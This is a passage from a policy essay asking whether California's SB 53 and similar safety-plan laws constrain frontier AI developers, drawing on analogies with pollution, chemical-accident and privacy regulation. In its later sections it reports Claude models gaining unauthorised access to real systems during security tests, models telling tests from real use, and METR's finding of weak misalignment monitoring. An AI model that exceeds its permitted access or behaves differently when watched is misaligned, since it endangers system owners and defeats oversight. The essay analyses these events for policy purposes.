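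How much a plan constrains a developer is a separate question from how much it improves safety. While writing its plan, a developer might discover an easy precaution and adopt it willingly, which makes its models safer without constraining it. It might also spend a month on a report that nobody reads, which is a burden but makes nobody safer.

### Three views of the state laws

Supporters mostly describe the laws as a beginning. In an October report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In a November study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step". They expect other laws to follow it and want California to prepare for, among other things, AI that fully automates AI research. By this reasoning, SB 53 could be worthwhile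 even if it constrained nobody, as long as officials learned enough from the disclosures to write better rules later.

This view goes back to the working group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued partly from history, including that of the tobacco companies, which for decades hid evidence from the public that smoking was harmful. A duty to disclose is a good remedy for that kind of secrecy, but a weaker one when the developer itself does not know what its model can do.

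Other critics think the laws are too weak to bind anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed using SB 53 as a national model, objects that nobody systematically checks compliance. Stanford Law School scored the act against ten principles and judged it a "foundational but limited regulatory regime". The San Francisco Public Press attributes the weakness to lobbying by the technology industry.

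Two arguments that are not specifically about SB 53 also call for government oversight of AI developers. Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argues that government has to ensure that AI laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, respond to the attacks that AI agents carried out during testing that summer by urging policymakers to oversee the creation of scientifically based protocols for AI research. SB 53 falls well short of MacCarthy and Beier's proposal because it requires a plan for internal use but lets each company choose its own testing procedures.

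Opponents say the laws burden developers for little gain in safety. When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that regulating how companies develop AI could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the largest firms. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* similarly argues that large firms can afford to comply with disclosure rules in general more easily than small ones. This objection is weak against SB 53, because a start-up with revenue below $500 million does not need a safety plan.

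Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is more favourable to the act but warns that its reports could become a formality. It singles out the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which could turn into "bureaucratic sludge" if officials don't analyse them. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) doubts that traditional regulation can do much about AI development. He thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their own countries, but that the structure of the global race to build more capable systems weakens attempts to regulate development. If he is right, a state law could slow the developers it covers while others carried on.

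The complaints that these laws are too weak and that they are too burdensome could both be right, because a law could require companies to file a lot of paperwork without changing their important decisions.

### Four premises

The case that safety plans constrain developers can be set out as an argument:

1. The plan commits the developer to something costly.
2. Somebody outside the company can see a breach.
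3. The expected sanction is larger than the gain from a breach.
4. The developer cannot cheaply rewrite the plan.
5. The developer therefore does the costly thing.

A plan constrains a developer only if all four premises are true of the same promise. If a developer publishes one promise that is hard to keep but that nobody can check, and another that anyone can check but that takes no effort to keep, neither constrains it.

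Only a few of the promises in these plans constrain developers. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' plans in 2025, the median score was 18 percent, and most plans left important steps to the company's discretion. Many of the more demanding promises also apply only once a model crosses a threshold, and the developer usually decides whether it has.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold in a developer's safety plan. In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of its own models, the *Risk Report* (2026), part of which covered the danger that AI will take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed that part with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July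 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a legally binding plan required expensive safeguards at such a threshold, the developer could save a lot of money by deciding, when in doubt, that its models had not crossed it.

Visibility is the weakest of the four premises for anything that happens inside a company. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. SB 53 was in force for the last few months of that period. Whether Anthropic broke its plan depends on whether the plan promised the filters for contractors as well as customers. The gap illustrates the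 visibility problem because it lasted eleven months and the public learned of it from Anthropic's own Risk Report.

Other companies have been less forthcoming. According to Herbosch, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Herbosch thinks uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may partly explain this.

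Even evaluators with wide access can't always publish their evidence. METR could freely publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate reason, since it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. But readers trying to judge whether the company is keeping its promises have to take METR's word for much of the evidence.

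The plans constrain developers' paperwork but usually not their releases, because a $1 million penalty is far smaller than the profit from releasing a major model a week early. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may lead to a costlier result, but its lead claims rely on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

The fourth premise is weak too, because SB 53 lets a developer loosen its plan if it publishes a justification. Six months after the act took effect, xAI dropped its only numerical conditions for release. Anthropic's Risk Report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its voluntary policy. These changes may not weaken the policy, since a new threshold can be stricter or clearer than the old one, but they show how routine it is for a company to change the thresholds that trigger its own precautions.

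### Why higher penalties are not enough

The last two premises interact. A developer that dislikes a promise can keep it, break it or rewrite it. Let *G* be what it costs to keep the promise, *B* the expected loss from breaking it, and *R* the cost of rewriting the plan, including lawyers' fees and bad publicity. A developer that cares only about money keeps the promise when

*G* < min(*B*, *R*),

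that is, when keeping it is cheaper than both alternatives. Suppose that Birch faces a 50 percent chance of a $1 million penalty for any breach, and that rewriting its plan would cost $2 million. It has to decide whether to publish a risk rating, which costs $100,000, and whether to delay a release for a week, which costs $65 million.

| | Publish a risk rating | Delay a release for a week |
|---|---|---|
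| Keep the promise (*G*) | $100,000 | $65 million |
| Break it (*B*) | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Rewrite it (*R*) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cheapest choice | Keep | Break |
| Cheapest choice if the penalty were $1 billion | Keep | Rewrite |

With a penalty of $1 billion, Birch would delete its promise to delay the release rather than break it, and would still release the model on the same day. Once *B* is larger than *R*, raising the penalty further adds no constraint.

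Legislators could make a high penalty more effective by requiring a delay before a developer can weaken its plan. If a looser plan took effect only 90 days after publication, Birch would have to hold its model back for nearly 13 weeks to lawfully avoid its promise. At $65 million a week, that would cost more than $800 million. Stricter changes could still take effect at once. A waiting period would also give developers another reason not to make a demanding promise in the first place, so it would work best with a minimum standard for what the plan must contain.

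Companies do not act like a single person who wants money, as the calculation assumes. A safety engineer who wants to run a test can now tell a manager that skipping it would be illegal, which in most offices is more persuasive than saying it would be unwise. Company lawyers also tend to dislike clear violations, even when the penalty is small. These internal pressures are probably the best reason to think that SB 53 constrains developers more than its penalties alone would. Their effect is very hard to check because the meetings where engineers win such arguments leave no public record. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made employees elsewhere less willing to make such arguments.

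### Pollution planning

The best evidence on whether a duty to plan changes conduct comes from pollution regulation. By the 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing pollution. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared these factories with factories in other states, using yearly data on just over 31,000 plants. Pollution was falling in much of the country, and a simple before-and-after study would have attributed that decline to the planning laws.

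Bennear found that the planning laws reduced reported toxic releases by roughly 30 percent, and that factories subject to them were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because factories had by then made the easy improvements.

Planning laws for factories seem to have worked as a group, even though one of the best known, in Massachusetts, did not require factories to carry out their plans. This is encouraging in one respect for California's SB 53, which does require developers to follow theirs.

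But a factory that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it, so planning could save money. Some of the reduction probably came from managers noticing savings they had missed. This is a benefit, but not constraint in the sense used here. AI developers may find a few savings of this kind, such as better logs that also help engineers fix faults, but they will not profit from holding back a model that customers want.

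Part of the measured improvement may not have been real. Factories had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount of it, so a factory that fell just below the limit dropped out of the figures even though it still polluted. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40 percent of the reported decline might have come from such limits. AI developers also report on themselves, and their reports contain nothing as easy to count as pounds of a chemical.

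### Chemical accidents

Chemical plants' safety plans are a closer match for those of frontier AI developers, because they are meant to prevent rare disasters rather than everyday pollution. Since 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required plants that hold large amounts of listed dangerous chemicals to file a risk management plan. The plan covers the worst possible accident, the plant's accidents over the past five years, and its programmes for prevention and emergency response.

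*Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* (Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues, 2003) analysed the first set of plans, in which about 15,000 plants reported some 1,900 accidents from 1994 to 1999, or nearly 400 a year. The EPA later counted about 1,500 reportable accidents at such plants from 2004 to 2013, or around 150 a year.

That is a fall of roughly 60 percent, but it is much weaker evidence than Bennear's because the rule applied nationwide, so there were no similar plants without it to compare. Better equipment, earlier federal worker-safety rules and plant closures could all explain some of the fall. The EPA also inspects plants and requires the more hazardous ones to follow specific prevention steps, so even if the programme caused a reduction, that would not show that written plans work by themselves.

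A company can file a safety plan and still be unprepared for a risk the rules don't cover. The owner of a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, had filed a risk management plan for ammonia gas that described a leak as the worst case. In April 2013 a fire set off a different chemical, ammonium nitrate, which the EPA's rule did not cover, and the explosion killed 15 people. SB 53 also leaves out some risks, such as cyberattacks directed by humans.

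When an industry has hundreds of small accidents a year, a regulator can use the figures to tell within a few years whether it is becoming safer. No AI model has caused a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 defines, so another year without one is almost no evidence of the plans' effect. Smaller incidents would be more informative, but most are too minor for the act to require developers to report them.

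### Privacy promises

The closest legal parallel to a safety plan is a privacy policy. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, treats a company that breaks its published privacy policy as having deceived its customers. A 2003 California law goes further by requiring commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy conspicuously and comply with it. SB 53 sets much the same requirements for safety plans.

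*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) counted more than 170 privacy complaints that the FTC had brought since the late 1990s, nearly all of which companies settled. Lawyers studied the settlements to learn what the agency would tolerate, so a case against one company could influence many others. California's attorney general could build a similar body of cases under SB 53, but it would grow slowly because there are only about five large developers to sue.

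The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order after the FTC accused it in 2011 of breaking promises about users' privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, for violating the order. Breaking a published promise can therefore become very expensive, but Facebook's penalty came eight years after the first accusation and only after a second violation.

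The order also required regular outside assessments. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Its report covered a period in which Facebook learned that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained data on millions of users. Illinois's AI auditors, whom the developers will likewise choose and pay, could make a similar mistake.

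Even with the FTC enforcing privacy policies, companies did not promise everything the agency wanted. Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, compared 261 policies with the agency's guidelines and found that the average policy met about 40 percent of them. A company whose privacy policy lets it share data with "partners" for "business purposes" can do almost anything without breaking the policy. Safety plans full of phrases like "as appropriate" carry the same risk. SB 53 at least requires a plan to cover ten subjects. Customers who dislike a vague plan also have more influence than most website users, because banks and government departments negotiate their contracts.

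### How AI developers kept voluntary promises

Developers made safety promises long before any state could penalise them for breaking one, so their record from those years gives a rough idea of what they do without a legal duty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent.

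The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights against theft, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. Good security is expensive, so this may be a sign that companies neglect costly promises. But the study relied on companies' disclosures, so the scores are better evidence of what outsiders could confirm than of what the companies did. A company may have good reason not to describe its defences.

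OpenAI broke a promise that was easier to measure. In July 2023 it said that it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team doing this research, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to that amount. If the promise had been part of a binding safety plan, the attorney general could have demanded the records of how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

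The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards cost money to build and sometimes block harmless questions from paying customers. No American state required them, and Anthropic introduced its own in May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53.

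The precautions developers took voluntarily before SB 53 took effect make it harder to credit the law with similar precautions later. A company that paid for safeguards in 2025 might well have paid for them in 2026 without the law.

### Costly decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

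Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, which meets the first half of the definition of constraint, but nothing public suggests that the decision meets the second half. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a model that is good at hacking, and Anthropic gave the danger itself as its reason. A binding plan might have strengthened the case for caution inside the company, but Anthropic also had commercial reasons for caution, because it sells to banks, hospitals and governments, and a wave of attacks using its model would have badly hurt its business.

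Accidents have prompted changes more visibly than the law has. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also described changes Anthropic had since made and said the company planned to work with METR on an independent review.

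In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow the development of frontier AI. OpenAI and xAI were among those that backed the proposal, according to White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. In October several leading companies agreed on a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation.

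In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced more concrete steps. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developer intends). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

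If the training delay pushes the next model's release back by the same six weeks, it would cost about $390 million at $65 million a week, the figure used for Birch. The effect on public safety looks much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) models the delay and estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which probably explains much of the gap between six weeks and a few days. The forecast does not count any benefit from better security when training starts, which was one of the delay's stated purposes.

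SB 53 probably did not cause the training delay either, because it lets a developer decide when to start training unless the developer's own plan restricts it. OpenAI's pause in training after Florida requested an injunction is more likely to have had a legal cause, but Florida has no safety-plan law.

SB 53's clearest effect is on what developers publish. Anthropic published its compliance plan twelve days before the law took effect, and xAI published one two days before. The timing is hard to explain without the deadline. A large developer that put a major model into wide use without a safety report, as Google did in 2025, would now risk a penalty. These are real changes in conduct, but they require little of developers.

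A study like Bennear's could not easily show how much more the law has done. Bennear could compare thousands of factories in states with and without a planning law. SB 53 took effect for about five large companies on the same day, and New York's and Illinois's laws will cover the same companies. The summer's incidents, the lawsuits and the federal government's interest in AI safety all came within the law's first year, so their effects are hard to separate from the law's. The best evidence would be internal, such as an email in which a manager cancels a release because it would violate the plan. A lawsuit could uncover such an email, but companies are usually sued over decisions that went wrong.

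### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

Developers report low risk, but METR's first review of Anthropic's Risk Report gives a reason to doubt that this shows their precautions are working. In the report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from very low in February to low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's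 methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the Risk Report. METR did not yet have the wider access that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions during the company's review. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical assessment to be published.

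If METR is right, the low risk in mid-2026 is little evidence of whether safety plans work. A developer whose models cannot yet cause a catastrophe will avoid one whether or not its safeguards are effective. Alder, the imaginary developer with the vague plan, would therefore have had the same good record as Birch.

This protection may not last long. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Testing may not give a clear warning either, because models have become better at telling a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues note. As models become more capable, safety will depend more on whether developers have kept their promises about monitoring, security and outside checks. Those promises will also become more expensive to keep, since a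 more capable model is worth more to its developer when it is ready for release.
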